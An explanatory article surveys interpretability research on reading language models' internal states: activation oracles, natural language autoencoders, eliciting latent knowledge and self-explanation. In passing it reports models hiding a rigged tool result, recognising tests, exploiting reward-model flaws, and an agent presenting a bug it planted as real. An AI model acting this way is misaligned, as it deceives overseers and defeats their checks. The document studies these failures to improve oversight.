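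Probes could still find the secret word inside the oracle when the oracle failed to name it, so the problem arose in the step from internal state to answer. A plausible reason is that the secret was present in every training example, so the oracle learned to ignore it because it couldn't help tell one correct answer from another. The experiment covered five words and one base model, and the gap between oracles was smaller for targets that had learned to refuse all questions about the secret. Still, it shows that an oracle's failure to mention a topic is weak evidence that the topic is absent.

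### Natural language autoencoders

With an oracle, the auditor still has to think of the right question, and her question may suggest an answer. In May 2026, Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues), which describes a method that needs no question. It uses two copies of the target model, a verbaliser and a reconstructor. The verbaliser takes an activation h and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and outputs ĥ, its estimate of h. Another researcher, Chalnev, independently developed a closely related design.

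Training rewards the verbaliser for explanations that let the reconstructor recover the activation. The reward, −‖h − ĥ‖², rises as the reconstruction error shrinks. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to reconstruct the activation more accurately from the verbaliser's text. No one has to label anything, and the reward doesn't require the text to be true or even readable.

In early experiments, some verbalisers began producing garbled text while their scores improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore asked another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text, and first trained both copies on the resulting summaries. They also penalised the verbaliser for drifting far from the style of these summaries. This keeps the explanations readable, but they start out as one model's guesses about what goes on in another.

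The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − mean(h)‖²

E stands for the average over many activations, and mean(h) is the average activation. The denominator is the error of a reconstructor that always outputs mean(h), whatever the explanation. If that error is 0.5 and the real reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A perfect reconstructor scores 1. Anthropic's autoencoders scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after the training on summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

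Such a tool takes a lot of computation to use. The verbaliser writes about 500 words or word fragments for each activation, and the target produces a new activation for every word fragment it processes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that explaining every activation becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand word fragments, which an agent can easily exceed in one task. Outsiders can't run the method on Claude because they don't have its activations, but Anthropic has released trained autoencoders for several open models, whose weights anyone can download.

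### Auditing Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, it replied in Russian, and the explanations mentioned Russian even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. This led them to suspect the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English with answers still in the original language.

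In another test, the model had to solve a sum using a calculation tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph, the kind of diagram Anthropic used to trace the Dallas question, supported this account. In both cases, the explanation gave the researchers an idea they could check by other means.

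The researchers also looked for signs that Claude knew it was being tested, because a model that recognises a test might behave better. For each conversation, they had a grader check the explanations at 50 random points in Claude's response for any mention of an evaluation. This flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. Of 16 actual evaluations, 10 had a rate of such mentions above 5%, and in 7 of those 10, Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate tended to fall when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, and it rose or fell as expected when they steered the model towards or away from awareness of being tested.

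Some state inside the model clearly responds to the difference between tests and real use. But Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this state need not be a belief, because a state that registers only how artificial a prompt looks would also pass all of these checks. The method also misses things. In an evaluation that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, Claude sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but even explanations taken right next to such a remark did not mention the suspicion.

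Anthropic ran a firmer test on a model with a planted secret. Its researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, such as a tendency to score recipes higher if they include chocolate. AI agents that investigated this model with a natural language autoencoder could discover the common cause of its odd habits without seeing its training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed, but they did not find significantly more of the habits themselves. The results also depended on the layer, and an auditor who doesn't already know the secret can't tell which layer to trust. Explanations from just before the middle of the network mentioned the scoring system, but those from two-thirds of the way through did not.

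Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a substantial rate of false claims in the explanations. They could check only claims about the text that the model had read, since nobody knows the truth about its internal states. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, one explanation named a chronicle that did not appear in the text. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations.

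The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, although the FVE kept rising. The extra training did make the explanations more informative on five tests with known answers, but some of the gains were small. On one test, accuracy rose only from 83% to 86%.

### A perfect score with every sentence false

The FVE can rise without the explanations becoming any truer. In a hypothetical example, a medical chatbot has only four possible activations, all equally common, each representing a different kind of user. A verbaliser and reconstructor have learned the following private code.

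| What the chatbot represents | Activation | What the verbaliser writes | What the reconstructor outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user is a child | (1, 0) | "The user is a doctor" | (1, 0) |
| The user is a doctor | (0, 1) | "The user is a journalist" | (0, 1) |
| The user is a journalist | (−1, 0) | "The user is a tester" | (−1, 0) |
| The user is a tester | (0, −1) | "The user is a child" | (0, −1) |

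The average activation is (0, 0), so a reconstructor that always outputs the average would have an error of 1. The real reconstructor has an error of 0, so the FVE is 1 − 0/1 = 1. Every explanation is wrong, yet each one lets the reconstructor recover the activation exactly. An auditor who wonders why the chatbot refused to discuss drug doses would read that it had identified the user as a doctor, when it had identified the user as a child.

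The four sentences can be assigned to the four activations in 24 ways, and each assignment scores 1 once the reconstructor has learned it. In nine of them, every sentence is false. The one correct assignment scores no higher than the rest because the score only compares reconstructed activations with the originals and doesn't measure whether the sentences are true.

Training on honest summaries makes such a complete swap unlikely in practice. A smaller failure requires no code. For example, the verbaliser might correctly write "The user is a child" but add "called Maria", which is false. If the reconstructor has learned to ignore names, its output and the score stay the same, so the verbaliser is not penalised for inventing the name.

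Šekrst and Geld contrast this with how researchers tested the account of the Dallas question. The researchers replaced the features for Texas with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". That test could have refuted the explanation because the result came from the original model, whereas the reconstruction score comes from a second model trained together with the verbaliser.

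Natural language autoencoders can pass a causal test, at least sometimes. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the autoencoder's explanation suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the explanation to a mouse, converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time, so the explanation carried information that affected what the model wrote next. Most claims in these explanations are never tested this way.

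### Identifying an activation and describing it

Later papers looked for both failures in autoencoders that other researchers can download. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) examined one for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B. The autoencoder's explanations scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Dingeto changed each of 1,517 specific claims in the explanations to a false alternative, and the reconstruction got worse for only about 2% of them.

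That figure is a lower bound, because the check often misses claims that do matter. In Dingeto's control, it detected only 28% of the topics that the activation was known to contain. Still, a second check gave a similar result. Paraphrasing an explanation hardly affected the score, but removing the words that carried its content ruined the score. The score seems to depend mostly on the explanation's general subject. Probes suggest that this is because the activations lack many of the details. They recovered specific facts about a third as well as the general subject, so the verbaliser probably had to make many of the details up.

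In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested how well the reconstructor could pick which of two explanations better fitted a real activation. It picked correctly in all 320 comparisons when the wrong explanation came from a different conversation, but only 60.2% of the time when the wrong explanation was a copy of the right one with one claim made false.

With a sample of 35, the result is compatible with guessing, which would give 50%. Denamganaï also had to assume that the original explanation was true, which it may not always have been. But the reconstructor had an advantage over any human auditor because it could compare both explanations with the activation itself.

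Private codes are harder to find in models of realistic size. Anthropic's researchers shuffled, paraphrased and translated explanations, and the FVE fell only slightly. Denamganaï had another model reword the explanations, which also did little damage. These tests are good at detecting codes that depend on exact wording, but they might miss a code like the one in the table, since a reconstructor that has learned to treat "doctor" as meaning a child could well do the same with "physician".

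A better check is to give the explanations to a second reconstructor that has never trained with the verbaliser. Dingeto did this in a simulation with made-up stories and market scenes, where the true content of every activation was known. All five standard training runs produced private codes. Between 53% and 89% of the coded claims affected the original reconstructor's output, but between 8% and 23% affected an independent reconstructor's output, while true claims kept their effect. So ordinary training can produce private codes, though nobody has yet found them in a large autoencoder.

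### Making the readers more reliable

The easiest fix is to find out which answers to trust. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares five ways to attach a confidence to an oracle's answer. It tests them on the secret-word task with four oracles, using 6,000 samples for each combination of method and oracle. A confidence is calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

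Asking the oracles how confident they were didn't work. One answered "100" almost every time, and another was on average more confident when it was wrong. Giving them a list of 20 candidate words and calculating the probability they assigned to each worked much better. Accuracy rose from 22% to 59% for one oracle and from 43% to 55% for another. At least nine in ten of the more confident half of the answers were correct. When the oracles wrote freely, they had often produced a generic word such as "secret" even though they had the information to pick the right one.

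But an auditor looking for an unknown goal has no list of candidates. In that case, Torrielli and colleagues recommend asking the same question twenty times, with some randomness in the answers, and using the share of answers that agree with the most common one as the confidence. Without tuning, this confidence differed from the true accuracy by about 6 percentage points on average for the best oracle and 18 for the worst. Five secret words with known answers were enough to tune the amount of randomness and reduce the error.

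Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a similar rule for their autoencoders. They trust claims more when they recur in the explanations of neighbouring words, and such claims were true more often. But agreement only shows that a reader is consistent, and a reader can leave out the same thing every time. Even when none of the twenty free answers contained the secret word, scoring the candidates still found it about one time in four.

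Confidence scores also don't help much when an answer is too vague to be wrong. Torrielli and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried activation oracles on safety tasks and found that about half of the free-form answers were too generic to check.

Denamganaï suggests training verbalisers with a reward for explanations that help to tell a true account from a similar false one, though this remains a proposal. Dingeto tried rewarding a verbaliser for claims that affect the reconstruction, and it learned to raise the reward by rearranging its sentences. An independent check found no improvement in the claims themselves.

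Dingeto therefore changed the target model instead of the reader. In this method, decodability supervision, developers choose in advance which content outsiders should be able to check. While the model trains, small linear classifiers try to find this content in its activations, and their errors count against the model:

total error = error in predicting text + w × error of the classifiers

The constant w sets how much the second part matters. The model therefore learns to keep the chosen content where a probe can find it. In the simulation, new verbalisers then stated this content correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared.

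On a small real language model, Pythia-160M, the gain was only partial. The task was to say which of 64 chosen words had occurred in a passage. A new verbaliser was right about 45% of the time, compared with 6% without the supervision, and any harm to the model's ordinary predictions was too small to distinguish from zero. Probes did better on the same activations. When the probes reported as many of the words as the verbaliser did, about 80% of their reports were correct, compared with 44% to 63% of the verbaliser's.

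Dingeto concludes that the verbaliser should propose claims and a probe should check them. Given a random pair of one true and one false claim, the probe scored the true one higher 96% of the time, compared with 82% on a model without the supervision. When an adversary chose the false claims to maximise the reconstruction score, the figure was still 95%, but it fell to chance on the model without the supervision.

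Both advantages applied only to the chosen words. For other words, the probe did no better than on an ordinary model. Developers can add the supervision to a finished model only by training it further, and the effect fades within a few hundred steps if training continues without the supervision. An outsider can therefore check a claim this way only if the developer expected someone to ask about it.

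## Asking the system to report what it knows

Developers can't foresee every question outsiders will have, so it would help if outsiders could ask the system directly. A language model will answer questions about anything, including its own workings. But someone has to train it to answer truthfully, and trainers can only reward answers they can check.

### The diamond in the vault

In 2021, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published a report on this problem, which it calls eliciting latent knowledge. Latent knowledge is what a system has worked out but doesn't show in its output. In the report's example, an AI system controls the sensors and defences of a vault with a diamond in it. The system predicts what the cameras will show after each series of actions it could take, then chooses a series that leads to a video its owners will like.

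Suppose a thief takes the diamond and props a photograph of it in front of the camera. The owners still see a diamond. But if the system predicted the video by working out what the thief would do, its activations contain the information that the diamond is gone.

To learn that fact, the owners train a reporter, a network that takes the system's activations z and a question q and produces an answer R(z, q). They train it on past cases where they know, or think they know, the right answer. This can produce what ARC calls a direct translator, which reads from z whether the diamond is there. It can also produce a human simulator, which uses z to predict what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

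| What happened | What the camera shows | Is the diamond there? (owners' record) | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody came | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took the diamond | Empty stand | No | No | No |
| A thief took it and left a photograph | Diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

Suppose the owners have 1,000 cases and a photograph fooled them in ten. The human simulator matches their records in all 1,000 cases and the direct translator in 990, so training favours the simulator. If the owners leave out the ten cases, the two reporters tie, and the data doesn't determine which one they get. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* likens the outcome to a coin flip. More cameras would catch more thieves, but the two reporters would still agree on everything the owners can check and could still differ on the rest.

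Choosing the simpler reporter may not help either. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. A system might track the vault using concepts that people don't use. Using those concepts to locate the diamond could then take more computation than imitating a person who looks at a screen.

ARC asks only for honest answers to straightforward questions, which are those with an unambiguous answer that the system knows, but even this has proved hard. ARC held a competition for solutions, evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded a total of $70,000 to eight of them. In a post about other approaches, it gave one or two counterexamples to each. These counterexamples are worst-case scenarios, so they don't show how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator.

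### Whose knowledge the answer contains

Researchers can address part of this question experimentally by planting knowledge in one model and keeping it from the model that does the reporting. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using language models that put another model's activations into words. They call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

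Patchscopes inserts a single activation from the target model into a reader model, along with a question. The reader is often a copy of the target and has no special training for the task. Latent Interpretation Tuning first trains the reader on questions and answers about activations, much as researchers later trained activation oracles. A typical test question asks for the currency of a country mentioned in the text the target has just processed. With Llama 3.1 8B as both target and reader, the trained reader answered correctly 64% of the time on average, compared with 38% for Patchscopes.

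A copy of Llama that received only the text, with no activations, also scored 64%, so that score alone doesn't show that the reader drew on the target's knowledge. Ministral, another small model, scored 68% from the text alone, higher than both methods. The researchers then trained a model to reconstruct the target's text from its activations. Answers based on the reconstructed text were about as good as the trained reader's on most kinds of question. A reader can therefore do well on such a test by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge.

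To separate the two sources, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues invented people and taught the target their home countries, favourite foods and other details. In one version, the details fitted the stereotypes associated with each name, and the trained reader named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the details among the people, the reader's score fell to 3%. In a third version, the people and their details were entirely fantasy, and both methods scored zero on every kind of detail, although the target had learned them.

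The reader's mistakes suggest that it drew on its own knowledge. When it read the activations of a target that had learned the shuffled details, its answers fitted the original stereotypes better than what the target had learned. In the reverse test, the reader had learned about the fantasy people and the target had not. A reader that relied only on the target's activations would have scored zero, but the trained reader gave the "right" answer between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the question.

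This is close to what a human simulator does, except that the answers reflect the reader's own expectations rather than a person's. The zero scores are weaker evidence than they look because the facts may not have been in the activations at all, as in the similar test of activation oracles. The reverse experiment doesn't have this weakness, because the target had nothing to read.

### Training a model to explain itself

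ARC's problem arises because people supply the answers that training rewards. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) instead took most of the training answers from experiments on the network. They then asked whether a model learns to explain itself better than another model learns to explain it.

In one task, the researchers gave the target the words "Paris is the capital of", then replaced one of its activations with the matching activation from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the target's next word would change and what it would change to. In another, they gave the target a multiple-choice question with a line such as "Hint: A" at the end, and the explainer had to predict how the target would answer without the hint. The target was Qwen3-8B in both tasks, and a prediction counted only if it was completely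 right.

| What the explainer had to predict | Qwen3-8B, trained | Llama 3.1 8B, trained | Qwen3-8B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect of replacing an activation | 64% | 54% | 5% |
| The effect of removing the hint | 83% | 58% | 9% |

A model's ordinary self-reports may be of little use. Removing the hint changed the answer in roughly half the cases, but untrained Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6% of them. Training fixed most of this problem, and Qwen learned to explain itself better than Llama learned to explain Qwen.

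The third task suggests that a model's close relatives can explain its features as well as the model itself can, so its success may not depend on an ability to look inward that other models lack. The target was Llama 3.1 8B, and explainers had to describe what kind of text activates a given feature, one of the directions found by a sparse autoencoder. A judge compared each description with a reference label and scored the match. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 out of 100 on its own features. Its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, and a version of Llama 3.1 tuned to follow instructions both scored 77, while the unrelated Qwen3-8B scored 70.

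The gap was much wider for whole activations. Llama 3.1 8B and its predecessor both scored around 50 on a different scale, against 21 for Qwen, so a close relative has nearly the same advantage as the model itself. Llama 3.1 70B, which has nearly nine times as many weights as the 8B model, scored only 13. Its score rose to 34 when the researchers first trained a conversion between the two Llama 3.1 models' activations. Li, Guo and colleagues conclude that an explainer does better the more its activations resemble the target's.

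The result with hints may also arise simply because a copy of Qwen can answer the question without the hint to find out how Qwen would answer it, whereas Llama has to predict a different model's answer. This helps with prediction but doesn't require any access to what happened inside Qwen.

Other researchers have looked for privileged access in questions about behaviour, with less success. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to judge claims about their own behaviour and, separately, about each other's. Training made both models much better at judging claims about themselves, but the other model did just as well after training on the same data. Song and colleagues, cited in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), found that models predicted their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their word choice is, no better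 than they predicted other models'.

A system's advantage in explaining itself is clearest when the explainer has to decode raw activations, because it helps to represent information in the same way. This is fairly good news for outsiders, since an auditor who distrusts a system could train an older, related model to explain it and wouldn't have to rely on the system's own honesty.

Labels from experiments also remove one reward for telling people what they already believe. But these experiments can only show what the network does, such as which word it would produce if someone changed an activation. They can't supply the right answer to "Is the diamond in the vault?" when nobody can look. Li, Guo and colleagues want people to check such explanations against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

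### What a model can put into words

Some of what a model computes may not be available to it for reporting at all. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the representations that are. The paper, which Anthropic published in July, introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, it uses the average

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ,

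which describes how a small change to the activation h_ℓ shifts the final activation, at the same place in the text or later. The researchers took the average over a thousand texts. They then multiplied J by h_ℓ and used the model's own last step to convert the result into a score for every word in its vocabulary. Because of the averaging, the top words are those that the activation tends to make the model say across many contexts, whether or not it says them in this one.

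For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list for Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens also gives each word its own direction in activation space, so the researchers could replace the "spider" component of the activation with "ant". The model then answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new word 70% of the time.

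The model's reports depended on the same directions. When the researchers asked it to think of a sport and name it, it named soccer. After they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby one, it named rugby. They also built concept vectors by a different method and split each into the part that the lens can express in a few words and the remainder. Swapping the expressible part, which made up only 6–7% of the vector's variance, brought the new item into the model's top five answers 59% of the time. Swapping the remainder did so 5% of the time, and even that effect disappeared when the researchers stopped the remainder from reaching the expressible part in later layers.

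The results about what doesn't pass through this channel are more worrying for outsiders. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model then said the passage was in French when asked, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so it was using information about the language that its answers no longer reflected.

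A similar test used text with lines of roughly equal length. While continuing the text, the model broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers did appear, and the model answered 46. Replacing every number in the forties with one in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but did not move the line breaks.

If a user asks such a model why it broke a line, the question itself may cause the model to put into reportable form something it had been using in another form. The answer can be accurate about the text and still describe a representation that played no part in the decision. In Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), two neuroscientists whom Anthropic invited to comment compare this to well-documented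 cases in which people invent explanations of their own mental processes. They also cite an earlier Anthropic finding that a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with the method it used.

In every layer, the part that the lens can express accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. This doesn't measure how much of its knowledge a model can report, because much of the remainder seems to be grammar and bookkeeping, and the line lengths show that information can become reportable when a question calls for it. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't predict whether a given computation will use the reportable part. An outsider therefore can't tell from an answer alone whether it concerns a process that the model can describe.

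The lens can only name concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection", a trick that hides instructions in a text, shows up as two separate words. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the model relates them. The researchers couldn't make sense of some lists, and they don't know whether these reflected noise, concepts without a short name or something they had failed to recognise. A machine-only concept, one in M−H, would be most likely to end up in one of these lists.

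Reportable representations can still make a system more honest. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted records of tasks and trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect at that point on how it should act. They then tested it without interruptions on 27 cases in which an agent had failed to find a software bug, planted one in the code and had to summarise its progress. On a scale from 0 for admitting the fabrication to 1 for presenting the bug as real, the average score fell from 0.25 before training to 0.07 after it. When the researchers suppressed the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22.

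An agent that hides a planted bug resembles the vault system, because its activations contain something that its reader can't see. But these researchers knew the bugs were fake and could grade the summaries. The experiment doesn't test ARC's question, which is whether honesty learned on cases like these carries over to cases that nobody can grade. The commentary also includes Neel Nanda's replication of some of the workspace findings on an open model, so those findings don't rest on Anthropic's models alone.

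### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim call for new words because they see understanding AI as a communication problem. If a machine's concept doesn't match any human concept, each existing word covers too much or too little, and a full description may be too long to use in conversation. People solve this problem among themselves by coining words such as "doomscrolling", which gives everyone a short name for a pattern of behaviour. A word for a machine concept should be specific enough to be informative and general enough to be worth learning.

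One might object that ordinary words can be combined to describe almost anything, and that scientists have always defined new terms by means of old ones. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, provide some evidence on both sides. Their method adds a new word to a finished language model. A model represents each word in its vocabulary by a list of numbers, called an embedding, which serves as the input to the first layer. The researchers added one embedding, e, and trained it while all the model's other weights stayed fixed:

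e* = the e that minimises the average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻).

Here x is a request that ends with "Give me a ~ answer", where ~ stands for the new word. y⁺ is a response that shows the concept, and y⁻ is the model's normal response. The loss L falls as y⁺ becomes more likely, both in absolute terms and relative to y⁻. The model has to learn the word's meaning from the responses that follow it, without being given a definition, as a person might learn a word from hearing others use it.

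The researchers used Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model, and seven concepts, such as flattery and wrong answers. For each concept, a stronger model wrote responses to 700 questions, three per question. Hewitt and colleagues then measured on 100 other questions how far the new word moved the model from its normal behaviour towards the training examples:

score = (result − normal behaviour) / (training examples − normal behaviour).

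For example, Gemma normally wrote 42.9 sentences per answer, and the training examples for "single sentence" averaged 1.2, so a word that cut Gemma's answers to 22 sentences would score about 50%.

Next, the researchers asked Gemma what each new word meant. It could produce descriptions and synonyms, although its training had included neither. To test these answers, they replaced the new word in the prompt with the description and measured the effect again, a method they call plug-in evaluation.

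| Concept | New word | Gemma's description | Gemma's best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words worked well for everything except long answers. They were also tested on five more specialised concepts from AxBench, the steering benchmark on which plain prompts did best. For four of the five, a new word steered Gemma about as well as a written description of the concept.

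Gemma's descriptions did nearly as well as the new words themselves, at 83% against 92%. This seems to favour the objection, since ordinary English captured most of what the new words did. But all seven concepts were human ones to begin with, so it's not surprising that English could express them. The frequent use of "like" is a partial exception, because Gemma mostly failed to describe it even though it's easy to describe.

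One concept in the study does come from a machine. Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability, along with words for shorter answers and answers with more numbers. They could then ask for different combinations of the three. Giving Gemma examples in the prompt generally failed to convey the concept of higher probability, which makes this a better case for new words. The result shows that one machine can pick up the concept from another, but not whether a person could learn it.

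### Descriptions that only work on machines

Plug-in evaluation tests a description on the original model, which the reconstruction score of a natural language autoencoder does not do. Yet a description can pass this test even if it would mislead any human reader.

Hewitt and colleagues discovered this by accident when they asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word for single-sentence answers. Its list included "lack", which seemed odd, but they tried it. The request "Give me a lack answer" cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe this way, the reply included "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." "Lack" also reduced the median answer from 37 sentences to 4 on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model that had never trained on the new word.

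The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. To both models, "lack" can work as a request for brevity, but a person told that the new word meant "lack" would not know what to expect. The descriptions can have the same fault, though less obviously. Gemma described the word for wrong answers in terms of incomplete, incoherent or meaningless text, and compared such answers to "a digital shrug". A user who read this would expect broken sentences and might well accept a fluent but false answer. Yet Gemma's description of this word scored 127% in plug-in evaluation, which means it made the model's answers even more wrong than the training examples.

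A high score therefore shows that a description carries information a model can use, but only a test on people can show whether it also informs them. Machine-only synonyms also complicate the idea that machines need new words while people can rely on old ones. "Lack" is an existing word, yet it had a different meaning for the machine than its usual one.

### A model that teaches its user

Even an accurate new word is of little use to someone who doesn't yet have the concept. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the model should teach the concept. They use the term "agentic interpretability" for a conversation in which the model actively helps a user understand the model. Over several turns, the model builds up a picture of what the user knows and where she is confused, and uses it to decide what to explain next.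 The user also forms a better picture of the model.

The paper borrows an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn most from tasks slightly beyond what they can do alone but can do with guidance. Suppose a chess model uses a strategic concept that no human player has. It might identify that a particular player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, then name the concept and set her puzzles that lead up to it. She could ask questions along the way. Without information about her, the model would have to guess at the right explanation or cover every possibility at great length.

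All the paper's examples are hypothetical, and testing the approach would be difficult because the user's replies are part of the method. Two people who start with the same question may have quite different conversations, and a third person can't repeat either exactly. Other language models could play the user in some tests, but only to an extent. The paper also suggests ending each conversation with a written summary that other people can examine and dispute.

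A more basic problem is that the model can mislead the person it is teaching. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach suits cooperative models and recommend inspecting the network directly when deception is a serious possibility. In 2025, they thought most advanced models were not yet consistently or severely deceptive, which gave people time to catch up. But cooperative behaviour in a conversation is limited evidence that the model is cooperative. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude's activations sometimes contained words such as "fake" and "fictional" during safety tests, and that suppressing them could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not shown before.

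An explainer can also mislead without any intent to deceive. Agentic interpretability depends on a model keeping track of what the user believes, and so does ARC's human simulator. If developers reward explanations that leave users feeling they have understood, the easiest ones to give will be those that fit what users already think. For example, a teacher would satisfy a medical student who pictures bacteria eating glucose by agreeing with them.

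Kim and colleagues suggest a partial safeguard, which they compare to brain surgery on an awake patient. Researchers would change something inside the model during the conversation and ask it to explain the effect. A deceptive model would then have to keep its story consistent with changes the researchers can see. Gurnee and colleagues ran a simple version of this in the workspace experiments. They told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and when they inserted a concept such as lightning, Claude named it in most trials.

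The Spanish passages show why this isn't enough. The model's report again changed to match the researchers' intervention, but its writing did not. An explanation can therefore match an intervention and still be wrong about what produces the behaviour.

To find out whether a model teaches users or merely agrees with them, a tester needs cases in which the user starts with a false belief and the tester knows it's false. Chess can supply many of these, because players can try a move and see what happens. In the case of the diamond behind the photograph, the tester would have to open the vault to know whether the user's belief was false.

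## Teaching people what a superhuman system has learned

Chess is a good way to test what people can learn from a machine, because computers have worked out the best move in every position of some endings. In the 1980s, an expert studied one of these endings, which let researchers see how much he could learn from answers that were never wrong.

### An expert and a perfect database

Ken Thompson, an American computer scientist, completely computed the chess ending of king and two bishops against king and knight and stored the results in a database. A. J. Roycroft, a British specialist in chess endings, studied the ending, and researchers then tested how well he played it. His own account is *Expert against Oracle* (1988). In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) call Roycroft the world's foremost endgame scholar and report that he achieved at least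 partial mastery of the ending but could not master all of it.

A complete database of a chess ending shows whether White can win from any position, how many moves it will take and which move is best. But each entry covers only one position. The ending of two bishops against a queen has about a hundred million positions, and looking at one per second without stopping would take more than three years. To play such an ending unaided, a player needs a few ideas that cover many positions, such as where to drive the enemy king, and the database doesn't contain any.

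Michie and Hayes-Michie went on to the ending with the queen, which people considered even harder. They took one of the longest winning lines from the database, sent it to 13 grandmasters and asked them to divide it into phases. The line was complete and correct, so the grandmasters only had to recognise which moves belonged together. Three replied, and all three asked the researchers not to make their comments public. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the complexity of the problem had awed the grandmasters, though some of those who didn't reply may have been busy.

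MYCIN's rules also came without reasons, but Clancey could ask the physicians who had written them. Nobody knew the reasons behind Thompson's answers. Michie and Hayes-Michie call a domain "ultra-complex" when people have no effective concepts for it and experts can't construct any. They wanted machines to invent the missing concepts and then teach them to the experts.

### Michie's standard for a machine teacher

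Donald Michie was one of the founders of AI research in Britain. He and Hayes-Michie noticed that experts confidently claim to know their rules but usually can't state them, and that the problem gets worse as the skill gets more complex. Experts teach apprentices mainly through a well-chosen series of examples. Michie's group therefore wrote programs that learned rules from examples, for tasks such as classifying cancers of the lymphatic system. The rules helped their users understand their own field. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought it dangerous to automate tasks such as air-traffic control with knowledge that only a computer could interpret.

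In *Machine Learning in the Next Five Years* (1988), Michie proposed three grades of machine learning:

- Weak learning means that a program's predictions improve as it sees more data.
- Strong learning means that the program also states what it has learned in an explicit form.
- Ultra-strong learning means that the program can teach what it has learned to a person, who then performs better than she would have after studying the same data on her own.

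The comparison in the last grade affects how much of people's improvement is credited to the program. Suppose chess players solve 20% of a set of test positions, 35% after an hour with the examples a program learned from, and 50% after an hour with the program's rules. The program's teaching added 15 percentage points, not 30, because the players could have gained the other 15 by studying the examples.

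Thirty years later, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) tested this standard in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. Stephen Muggleton had worked on Michie's chess project, where he wrote algorithms that invent intermediate concepts. The 2018 study used inductive logic programming, in which a program searches for logical rules that fit examples and agree with given background knowledge. King (2026) recalls in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that by 1992 the technique was already producing rules about how a drug's structure affects its binding.

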